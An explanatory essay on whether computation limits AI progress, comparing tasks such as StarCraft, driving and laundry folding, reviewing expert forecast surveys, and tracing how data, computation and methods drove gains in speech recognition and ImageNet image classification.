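A simulator makes a task an easier test because it removes the limit on data that is separate from the limit on computation. StarCraft is the extreme case, since the program practises in the same game it will have to play. Simulated practice also needs an automatic score. A game's software records who won, but a person may have to judge whether a robot has folded a shirt properly. At ten seconds a shirt, judging a million attempts would take nearly 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

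Existing recordings can substitute for a simulator as a source of data. People had already made enormous numbers of photographs and speech recordings for their own purposes, so a developer with more computation could find data to train on. Someone who believes that a lack of data generally limits progress could therefore still expect success in speech. Brooks pointed out in his argument about touch that there is no comparable archive of what fingers feel when they handle objects.

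The consequences of errors matter separately from the supply of data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made this distinction in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra. They discuss how a product such as a self-driving car has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from those failures, which may endanger people nearby.

Scaling laws make the problem worse, because with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the reducible error to a tenth takes ten billion times the computation. A transcript with one wrong word in twenty is still useful, but a car that makes a serious mistake at one junction in twenty is not. Proving that errors are rare also takes a lot of experience. A company needs about three million miles without a serious error to be 95 percent confident that its car makes fewer than one per million miles.

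A learner needs more data when the setting varies more. StarCraft has the same rules every time, whereas a household robot will meet objects and rooms that its designers never saw. Speech and photographs also vary enormously, but the available data covers much of that variety. So variety probably adds most to a test's difficulty when data is also scarce.

The table below applies these properties to five tasks. The entries are rough judgements, and the row on computation describes attempts, not results.

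| Property | Speech | Images | StarCraft | Driving | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a simulator turn computation into practice? | Very little | Very little | Yes, completely | Partly; other road users are hard to simulate | Partly; cloth and contact are hard to simulate |
| Is scoring automatic? | Yes, once people have transcribed the test | Yes, once people have labelled the test | Yes | Partly; software can count collisions but not all bad driving | Sometimes; often a person must judge |
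| How much recorded data exists? | A lot | A lot | A lot, and self-play adds more | A lot, but few recordings of rare dangers | Little |
| How costly are rare errors? | Usually cheap | Usually cheap | Harmless | Potentially fatal | From a dropped sock to an injury |
| How varied is the setting? | Wide | Wide | Narrow | Wide | Very wide |
| Has anyone tried large computation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly inside companies | Yes in simulation, less with real robot data |
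| Kind of test | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Driving and manipulation are hard tests for different reasons. Cars with cameras can record large amounts of ordinary driving, so the main obstacle is the very low error rate that safety requires. A laundry robot can drop a sock without doing harm, but it has far fewer recordings to learn from. Failure in driving might therefore show that computation doesn't make a system reliable, while in manipulation it might only reflect a shortage of data.

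A task can also become an easier or harder test over time. If someone built an accurate simulator of cloth, folding laundry would become an easier test, and a later success would be weaker evidence for the claim.

### What experts expected

Forecasts are a useful check on hindsight. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. For each of 32 tasks, a random group of at least 24 respondents estimated when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

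Half the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The others estimated the chance of success within ten years and within two longer periods. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. AI Impacts, the forecasting research group that helped run the survey, reports the median answers to each form of the question in a fuller account, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

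| Task | Years to a 50% chance, both forms combined | Median years, when asked for a year | Median chance within ten years, when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 5.6 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using video of the screen | 6 | 5 | 70% |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 | 10 | 65% |
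| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 | 10 | 57.5% |

Respondents expected laundry folding and StarCraft in about 2022 and speech transcription in about 2024, so they didn't expect manipulation to take longer than games. This order isn't reliable, though. Respondents who gave probabilities thought laundry folding was the least likely of the four tasks to be achieved within ten years, and with about 30 people per task, the gap of a few months between laundry folding and StarCraft is too small to be meaningful.

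The survey covered driving only as the job of truck driver, which respondents gave a 50 percent chance of being automated by 2027. AI Impacts warns against comparing such dates with those for tasks, because automating a whole occupation should take much longer than automating a similar-sounding task.

These dates don't rank the tasks as easy or hard tests. Someone might have expected laundry-folding robots by 2022 because computers would get faster, or because companies would collect the necessary data. To separate these reasons, the survey would have needed a question about what would happen if computation grew but data didn't.

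One of the survey's questions asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. The survey opened in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times the 50,000 that Lee had probably played in his life. Respondents expected a program to succeed under this limit in 17.6 years, later than for any other game task in the survey. Go with unlimited self-play is an easy test of the computation claim, but limiting a program to as many games as a human plays makes Go mainly a test of sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs.

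Levermore (2023) judged that AI had advanced more slowly in games and robotics than the 2016 forecasts predicted, and faster in writing text and code. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the same questions to a much larger group of researchers and received 2,778 responses, which they reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the 2025 journal version, which has the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later.

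Among respondents asked for a year, the average forecast for speech transcription, excluding extreme answers, moved about 2.7 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The forecasts for the other two main tasks, laundry and StarCraft, moved by less than a year in opposite directions, which could easily be chance.

### What experts thought had driven progress

Survey respondents also estimated how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if one input to AI research had been scarcer. The table gives the median answers from 2016 and from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

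| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware became 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

In 2023 cheaper hardware again had the largest estimated effect, while algorithms fell to the bottom alongside researcher effort. But the estimates for the different factors were fairly similar, and Grace and colleagues concluded that this counts against the view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. They also found suspiciously many answers of 0 and 100 percent, which suggested that some people misunderstood the question.

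The hardware question describes a bigger change than the others, because it makes computing four times as expensive at the end of the decade as it really was, while the other questions halve an input. The survey uses a fivefold fall in price instead of the actual twentyfold fall because it is about half as large on a logarithmic scale. If progress depended only on the price of computing and rose with the logarithm of that fall, the loss would be 46 percent. If progress were proportional to the amount of computing a dollar buys, the loss would be 75 percent. The medians of 50 and 60 percent fall between these figures, so they are consistent with progress having depended entirely on cheaper computing.

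But the respondents didn't think we live in such a world, because they also expected large losses from halving the other inputs. The five medians add up to 210 percent in 2016 and 220 percent in 2022, so they can't be shares of the credit. They make more sense if each input is little use without the others. Funding also pays for computers, data and researchers, so it overlaps with the rest.

The question covered AI as a whole, so it can't show whether the balance is different for speech and for laundry.

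### Comparing returns across fields

A more direct approach is to compare how performance changed in each field as processing power grew. The mathematician Sarah Constantin tried this in 2017 and found that added processing power seemed to improve performance most in games.

Strength in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent. Constantin found that exponential growth in hardware had produced roughly linear growth in Elo ratings. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio of expected scores by ten, so performance measured by that ratio grew roughly exponentially, as hardware did.

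Image recognition, by contrast, appeared to be levelling off, and performance on language tasks had improved only steadily while computing power grew exponentially. She tentatively concluded that abilities far beyond human level were more likely in games and similar fields.

Constantin later added a correction about images, because gains measured in percentage points must shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Halving the error rate from 20 to 10 percent adds ten points of accuracy, while halving it from 2 to 1 percent adds only one. When she used the negative logarithm of the error rate instead, progress in the main image-recognition competition was roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

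The correction removes much of the contrast between games and images. Elo is already a logarithmic scale, and when errors are also measured on one, both fields show fairly steady gains as resources grow exponentially. The fields still differ in how far a system can improve. An image classifier can't do better than labeling every photograph correctly, but a game-playing program can keep improving until it plays perfectly.

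Constantin's comparison has weaknesses that better scales can't fix. Most of the trends were over time, so they don't separate the effect of computation from the effects of data and methods, a problem shared by the historical version of the computation claim. The trends also depended on the methods available at the time. Constantin saw no sign that deep learning had beaten the existing trend in language, but the transformer appeared later in 2017, and language models became the best-known example of gains from scale. Poor returns in a field may only mean that nobody has yet found a method that can use the computation.

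### Watching for transfer

Cotra proposed looking at transfer, which is how much training in one setting improves performance in another. In her conversation with Narayanan, she asked what would happen if AI systems learned mostly from games, code and simulated worlds, where data is easy to collect, and then performed well on messy real tasks where it isn't. This would connect the easy tests to the hard ones, because companies could use computation to produce practice in simulators and so improve performance on real tasks.

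Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In his view, systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but they will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. He agreed that significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against this view. Because both sides accepted the test in advance, neither can explain away the result as easily.

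Transfer is difficult to test. Cotra and Narayanan had no good benchmark for it, and Cotra said that building one requires knowing what a system was trained on, which outsiders don't know. If the training data already included many examples of the real task, good performance doesn't show transfer. A laboratory could avoid this problem by fixing the amount of real-world data, increasing only the computation spent on simulated practice, and measuring performance on the real task. If the simulated score rose but the real one didn't, the simulator would be the limit.

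A positive result could also be ambiguous. Cotra's example was a breakthrough in meta-learning, in which a system gets better at learning new tasks. Such a breakthrough would involve a better method as well as more computation, so it would support the claim that computation limits progress only if the method worked because of the extra computation.

Cotra also suggested a test of run-time computation. A small team would build an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but too slowly and expensively to sell, because it checked everything three times. Narayanan said such an agent would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. However, when they spoke in 2025, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation alone could make agents reliable.

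## Did more computation solve speech recognition?

Speech recognition is a fairly easy test of the claim that computation limits machine learning progress, and it has an unusually long record. Researchers have tested their systems on the same kind of telephone call since the 1990s, and progress seemed to stop for part of that time.

### How a recogniser turns sound into words

A recogniser starts from the short slices of sound that Brooks described, each split into frequency bands. A typical system takes a new slice every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech becomes 100 columns of numbers, with one number per band in each column.

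Before neural networks became dominant, a speech recogniser had several parts, which engineers built and tuned separately. An acoustic model estimated how well each slice of audio matched each speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in every word the system knew. A language model used counts of short word sequences to estimate which words were likely to come next, so that the system could choose between "two" and "too". A search program then looked for the sentence with the best combined score.

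Neural networks entered this pipeline in the early 1990s, but according to *Deep Speech* (2014), they replaced only one stage of it. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a system from the Chinese company Baidu in which a single network performs most of the stages. At each step, the basic version of the network gives a probability to every letter, to a space, and to a "blank" meaning no new letter. The program merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. A separate language model still helps choose the final wording.

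The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says the ten words "please bring the blue folder to my office at nine", and the transcript reads "please bring a blue folder to office at nine thirty". One word is wrong ("a"), one is missing ("my") and one is added ("thirty"), so the rate is 3/10, or 30 percent. All errors count equally, even though the added "thirty" could make someone late and the "a" does no harm. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 percent.

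### The plateau and what followed

The standard test of conversational speech recognition uses two collections of telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, usually more casually.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reproduced the official US record of error rates on transcription tasks, along with the speech researcher Roger Moore's view that progress was slowing. Moore thought that error rates on conversational speech were approaching a floor between 20 and 50 percent. He had also extrapolated from studies of broadcast news, in which each doubling of the training data lowered the error rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points. If that trend had continued, eliminating errors would have required between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training speech.

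Speech recognition error rates were already falling below their earlier floor when Grace's report came out. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft replaced the older acoustic model with a many-layered neural network, and errors on telephone speech fell sharply. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, report that the lowest error rate on Switchboard fell within a few years from 14 percent to 8.0, then 6.6, then 5.8.

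### The dispute over human parity

The 5.8 percent came from Microsoft, which announced in 2016 that its system had matched people. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) found that the usual figure for human error, 4 percent, rested on a "personal communication", so they measured human error themselves. A commercial firm already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week. One week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without comment, and the firm's staff transcribed and checked them as usual.

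Saon and colleagues at IBM doubted the result and ran their own measurement. Three transcribers studied the official guidelines and listened to each call three or four times, and a fourth corrected their work.

| Transcriber | Error on Switchboard | Error on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contractor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
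| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system beat people on Switchboard by a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 of the test's roughly 21,400 words. On CallHome, Microsoft and IBM measured different human error rates mainly because Microsoft's contractor left out more words. Its staff omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times.

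Microsoft measured how accurately professionals transcribe at their normal pace, while IBM measured how accurately they can transcribe when they are careful. The choice of standard hardly matters on Switchboard, because the error rate of IBM's system was within the range of its own transcribers. On CallHome, even the worst transcriber, with no one checking the work, made clearly fewer errors than the machine. Switchboard was also an easier test than it looked, since 36 of its 40 speakers appeared in the training data. Later in 2017 Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, level with the best of IBM's transcribers, but that did not show that machines could match human transcribers on casual speech between people who know each other.

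### Design, data and computation

Microsoft's experiments help separate the causes. The table compares four acoustic models that Xiong and colleagues tested with the same simple language model. The middle column is calculated from the time a graphics chip needed to process an hour of training speech.

| Acoustic model | Training time per hour of speech, relative to the plain network | Error on Switchboard |
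|---|---|---|
| Plain network with many layers | 1 | 10.2% |
| Recurrent network, which carries information along the recording | 1.8 | 8.9% |
| Convolutional network, LACE design | 19 | 8.5% |
| Convolutional network, ResNet design | 50 | 8.6% |

The recurrent network achieved most of the convolutional networks' reduction in error with a small fraction of their extra computing time, so design mattered a lot. The comparison doesn't show how much computation alone would have reduced the error, because it didn't include a plain network given fifty times the computation.

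More data, better language models and combining systems also reduced errors. Training the ResNet on 2,000 hours of calls instead of 300 lowered its error from 10.0 to 8.6 percent on Switchboard and from 19.2 to 14.8 percent on CallHome. Better language models, trained partly on web text, then cut the Switchboard error to 6.6 percent, and combining several systems brought it to the final 5.8 percent. Computation also helped indirectly. Microsoft spread the training over many chips, which shortened it from months to between one and three weeks, and its researchers wrote that this made the work feasible.

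Amodei and colleagues at Baidu varied data and model size more systematically. They tested each model on ordinary speech, most of it read aloud, and on noisy speech.

| Change | Error on ordinary speech | Error on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| From 120 to 1,200 hours of training speech | 29.2% → 13.8% | 51.0% → 23.0% |
| From 1,200 to 12,000 hours | 13.8% → 8.5% | 23.0% → 13.6% |
| From 18 to 100 million parameters, same data | 10.6% → 7.8% | 21.4% → 14.2% |

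The first two rows mix the effects of data and computation, so they don't show that data alone reduced the error. Each model went through its training set up to 20 times, so ten times as many hours of speech could also mean ten times as much arithmetic. In the last row, only the model and its computation grew, and the error still fell by more than a quarter.

Training on more hours of speech helps little if the model is too small to learn from them. When Hestness and colleagues trained Baidu's design at several sizes, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. For models that were large enough, ten times as much data halved the number of wrong characters.

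### Scaling laws for speech

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, published the first scaling law for speech that treated computation separately. They trained networks on 23,000 hours of untranscribed commands that people had spoken to devices at home, and measured how well the networks predicted the next few slices of sound rather than how many words they got wrong. The reducible loss fell with computation with an exponent of 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for an older recurrent design, so halving it takes about 34 times the computation with transformers and 64 times with the recurrent design. Both designs approached the same irreducible loss, which suggests that the limit lies in the recordings. Droppo and Elibol left open how well lower prediction loss carries over to fewer wrong words.

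In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. This was 57 times as much as Baidu had used for English, and more than the lower of Moore's two estimates of the amount needed to reach zero errors. Whisper still made errors on every common test. A power law fits better than Moore's straight line, because under a power law the error falls by a constant fraction with each doubling of the data and never reaches zero.

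OpenAI did not publish Whisper's training data, so outsiders could not repeat the work with one factor changed. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, did something close to this with public recordings in 150 languages. They trained 13 models with the same settings and number of training steps. They increased computation on the same data by enlarging the model from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, and they increased the data for a 1-billion-parameter model without changing the computation.

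On six English tests, the average error fell from 12.1 percent with 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3 percent with 9 billion. Most of that gain came by 2 billion parameters, and going from 2 to 9 billion removed only 11 percent of the remaining error. Using the same settings at every size may have held the largest models back, so tuning each model separately might reduce the error further.

More data of the same kind also soon stopped helping. Several languages barely improved as the total grew from 22,500 to 180,000 hours, and a few got worse, probably because of interference from similar languages. Chen and colleagues then added 180,000 hours from YouTube, and errors in Korean, Polish and Dutch fell considerably. The new recordings raised the Korean total from 1,000 hours to nearly 12,000, but they also brought new speakers and settings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity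 from that of variety.

In a smaller experiment, *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) found that adding data reduced errors more than widening the model did. The model passes the sound through the same few layers several times. Widening it from 384 to 1,024 units, which gave it roughly seven times the parameters, lowered its error rate on clear audiobook speech from 11.3 to 9.0 percent. Increasing the training data from 100 to 960 hours lowered the error rate from 11.3 to 4.6 percent.

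The next table puts these results on one scale. The last five exponents come from simple calculations that use the published error rates and assume no irreducible error.

| Study | What grew | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Hours of transcribed speech | 0.30 (wrong characters) |
| Droppo and Elibol | Computation, transformers | 0.20 (prediction loss) |
| Chen and colleagues, English | Parameters, 0.25 to 9 billion | 0.18 |
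| Chen and colleagues, English | Parameters, 2 to 9 billion | 0.08 |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 languages with least data | Parameters, 1 to 9 billion | 0.12 |
| Looped transformers, clear audiobooks | Hours, 100 to 960 | 0.40 |
| Looped transformers, clear audiobooks | Parameters, about sevenfold | 0.12 |

The two exponents for transcribed hours are the highest in the table, but both come from training sets that are small by current standards, where extra hours help most. At 180,000 hours of similar recordings, the gains from more data had nearly run out too.

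The results were clearer for computation at run time. With the same amount of computation, a small recogniser can compare many candidate transcripts, while a large one may be able to consider only one. When Chen and colleagues' models used about the same number of operations at run time, the smallest had an error rate of 8.3 percent on difficult audiobooks, compared with 4.5 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model.

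### Where recognition stands

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of March 27, 2026. The best average word error rate was 5.4 percent on short English clips, which include audiobooks, meetings and speeches in the European Parliament. On long recordings, such as interviews and company earnings calls, the best rate was 7.3 percent. The best average for five other European languages was 2.7 percent, but those clips are mostly read aloud, so the lower rate doesn't show that English is harder to transcribe.

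These averages hide large differences between conditions. The figures below come from different years and systems, and those from 2015 and 2017 are almost certainly out of date.

| Condition | Machine error | Human error on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear English audiobooks, 2025 | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Casual English phone calls between friends and relatives, 2017 | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| English read in a bus, café or street, 2015 | 21.8% | 11.8% |
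| English read with a European accent, 2015 | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| Taiwanese Mandarin, 2025 | 18.7% of characters | not measured |
| The 50 languages with least training data in *OWLS*, 2025 | 45% | not measured |

All the human figures except the one for phone calls come from Baidu's tests, in which online workers typed what they heard and Baidu counted the better of two attempts. Careful professionals would probably do better.

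The leaderboard has no separate ranking for distant microphones, overlapping speakers or strong accents. Srivastav and colleagues point to other comparisons, including one of noisy speech recorded from across a room, and conclude that no single model is best everywhere. A meeting transcript also has to show who is speaking. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) introduced a test of this with 297 long recordings in six languages. Systems must identify each speaker and mark the start and end of every utterance. Earlier multilingual tests of dialogue used much shorter recordings.

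Size is now a poor guide to accuracy in English. Nvidia's Parakeet, with 0.6 billion parameters, has an error rate of 6.1 percent on the short clips, compared with 6.6 percent for Mistral's Voxtral Small, which has 24 billion. Parakeet runs about sixty times faster. The error rate for Whisper Large v3, a later version of OpenAI's model, is 7.4 percent. These systems also differ in data and design, and Parakeet handles only English. But a developer in 2026 doesn't need the largest model to get close to the best accuracy.

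### Which version of the claim fits

Speech recognition fits the historical version of the computation claim, but we can't tell from the record whether computation caused most of the progress, because training sets grew from 12,000 hours at Baidu to 680,000 at OpenAI while chips also got faster. Moravec's explanation of earlier speech systems, which credited hardware, has the same weakness. The controlled experiments suggest that computation was necessary, since small models couldn't use the extra recordings, and that new designs often helped as much as a large increase in computation.

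More computation is enough for clear read speech if the transcripts already exist, and little room for improvement remains. Doubling the largest OWLS model from 9 to 18 billion parameters left the error on clear audiobooks unchanged at about 2 percent. Amodei and colleagues estimated that reference transcripts have an error rate of up to about 1 percent, so some of the remaining error may come from the transcripts rather than the model.

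Where errors are still common, larger models often reduce them, but not reliably. In the 50 languages with the least data, each with under 35 hours of training speech, the average error rate fell from 59 to 45 percent as the model grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters. The error rate for Swahili, which had about 13 hours, fell from 50 percent with the smallest model to 18 percent with the largest. For Afrikaans, which had under 6 hours, it was 87 percent with the smallest model and 92 percent with the largest, which was 72 times the size. The models may have confused Afrikaans with Dutch, a similar language for which they had far more training speech.

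Scale also reduces some kinds of error more than others. Chen and colleagues tested the models on Chinese and Japanese, scoring them once on the written characters and once on the sounds alone. Small models already recognised the sounds well, and larger ones improved mainly at choosing the right characters. So the extra computation seems to have improved knowledge of the written language more than recognition of sounds. If this holds generally, scale should help less when a distant microphone or a second voice obscures the sound, although this experiment did not test such recordings.

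The marginal version depends on prices. IBM's transcribers needed roughly 15 hours of work for each hour of audio, so transcribing 1,000 hours equally carefully would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. But cheaper transcripts may be good enough. Most of Microsoft's training calls were transcribed with a quick method that had an error rate of 9.6 percent in an earlier study, yet the system trained on them reached an error rate of 5.8 percent.

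Developers can also use computation to reduce the need for transcripts, by first training a network on untranscribed audio. Meta's Omnilingual ASR was trained this way and covers more than 1,600 languages, far more than anyone has transcribed on a large scale. Its error rate on the five European languages is 4.4 percent, better than Whisper Large v3's 4.8 percent, but its error rate on the short English clips is 8.1 percent, well behind the leaders. Covering so many languages in one model may explain some of that gap.

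## How much of the progress in image recognition came from computation?

Data, chips and network designs improved together in both image and speech recognition, but researchers have tried harder to measure what each contributed in image recognition. Most of their measurements use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million examples and then sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories. The main score was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. Top-1 error allows only one guess.

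### What AlexNet changed

In the leading systems before 2012, researchers designed features by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each small patch of a picture, and a separate program learned to classify photographs from those features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which learned its own features from the pixels, in the ImageNet competition. It won with a top-5 error of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

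The basic design was more than twenty years old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, last updated in 2022) attributes much of the delay to slow computers, which as late as 2009 forced researchers to use smaller models or train on fewer examples.

Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits convolution, which applies the same small filters repeatedly. Switching to GPUs made training 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs. At a thirty-fifth of that speed, it would have taken about six to seven months.

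But faster chips weren't enough by themselves. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest, credits the large training set and an efficient program as well as the GPUs. Methods had also improved since 1989. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network and added modern techniques. These techniques cut the network's error rate by more than half with no extra data or computation.

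### Larger networks and larger collections

Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 63 percent with AlexNet to 91 percent with CoCa in 2022. Training runs also grew over this period. Training ResNeXt-101 in 2017 took more than ten days on eight GPUs, while training Meta Pseudo Labels in 2020 took 11 days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips. Thompson and colleagues note that most of this growth came from using more machines for longer, so costs rose almost as fast as computation.

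For several years researchers kept the same training photographs and built deeper networks. ResNet, from 2015, added connections that carry a signal past some of the layers, which made very deep networks much easier to train. Researchers then moved to larger image collections. In 2019 Google researchers trained BiT-L on about 300 million photographs and then adjusted it to ImageNet's categories, reaching about 87.5 percent accuracy. Vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture somewhat like words in a sentence, later added about three percentage points with even larger networks.

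As with speech, this history alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from computation and how much from data and design. Researchers have tried three main ways to estimate each one's share.

### The computation needed to match AlexNet

One way to estimate this is to hold accuracy fixed and measure how much less computation newer designs need. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained popular image networks and counted the training FLOP each needed to reach 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, the level of their own copy of AlexNet.

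| Network | Reduction in computation compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 11× |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 21× |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 44× |

The computation needed halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet saved computation mainly by learning in fewer passes through the photographs, about 4 instead of AlexNet's 90. Each pass also took half as much arithmetic. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper, so better methods reduced the cost of training more than better chips did.

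The figure of 44 depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their parameters during training. This often made those networks look two to four times more efficient, though it barely affected their final accuracy.

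Even so, they think 44 is probably too low as a measure of progress in methods, because the comparison starts with AlexNet and leaves out how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, which might have been an astronomical amount. On the other hand, the comparison counts only final training runs. EfficientNet's developers found its design partly by automated search, so some of the reduction in training computation came from computation used in that search.

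The measure can show how much computation a newer method replaces at one level of accuracy, but not what raised accuracy from AlexNet's level to 91 percent.

### A formula for dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to answer that question by fitting a formula to 124 published image networks. They assumed that top-1 accuracy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D), where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

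C represents computation and D represents data. Each also includes the year, which stands for better methods:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation ÷ AlexNet's)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(photographs ÷ AlexNet's)

The two numbers multiply, so a shortage of either data or computation limits accuracy, however much there is of the other. The next table applies the formula to a network with AlexNet's resources.

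| Change | Predicted top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| 100 times the photographs | 63.0% |
| 100 times the computation | 71.2% |
| Methods from 2017 | 73.2% |
| 100 times the computation and methods from 2017 | 79.5% |
| All three changes | 82.2% |

In this example, five years of better methods helped slightly more than a hundredfold increase in computation did, and both helped far more than a hundredfold increase in photographs. The better methods helped almost entirely by using computation more efficiently. Their effect on how efficiently photographs were used was too small to distinguish from zero.

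Computation adds 10.5 percentage points if it comes first but only 6.3 if the better methods are already in place. Because this contribution depends on the order, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the example with only computation and methods, computation gets the average of 10.5 and 6.3, which is 8.4 points, or 45 percent of the total gain.

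Here are their results for some well-known networks.

| Improvement | Methods | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large vision transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Methods mattered most in the early years, when the training photographs stayed the same. Later, computation and data mattered more. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, methods produced only a quarter of the gain.

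The shares are imprecise. The formula uses the year to represent everything that improved over time, including software and researchers' skill at choosing settings. Computation also grew over time, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the year. The yearly effect of better methods on computation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.028 to 0.212. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to make prior assumptions about the size of each effect, because their sample was too small to estimate the effect of data reliably without them.

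"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimates that better methods halved the computation needed every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. The halving time depends on the target accuracy. Under the paper's formula, it is 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60 percent and less than one month for 88 percent. Old methods might need almost unlimited computation to reach 88 percent, so the formula attributes nearly all the progress at that level to newer ones. Someone could therefore make either computation or methods look more important largely by choosing the target accuracy.

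### What more computation bought across the field

Thompson and colleagues collected 1,527 papers on images, language and speech, but few reported enough detail to calculate the FLOP used. Their main ImageNet result is based on 80 networks. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of top-1 error against the logarithm of training computation.

Computation alone explained 71 percent of the variation in error. The slope was about 0.08, so halving the error took more than 5,000 times the computation, with a 95 percent range of about 1,500 to 17,500. Scaling laws with small exponents usually follow this pattern, but this result covers a whole field whose methods were improving at the same time.

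Adding the year as a second factor lowered the slope for computation to 0.065. Some of the improvement attributed to computation in the simpler calculation was therefore better explained by the passage of time. At the lower slope, halving the error in a single year without newer methods would take about 46,000 times the computation. Three years of better methods reduced the error as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

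Thompson and colleagues estimate that the best network of 2022 used about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 200,000 times AlexNet's total. With that increase and ten years of better methods, their fit predicts an error of about 9 percent, which is what the best network achieved. By this rough estimate, about 61 percent of the fall in the logarithm of error came from computation and 39 percent from better methods.

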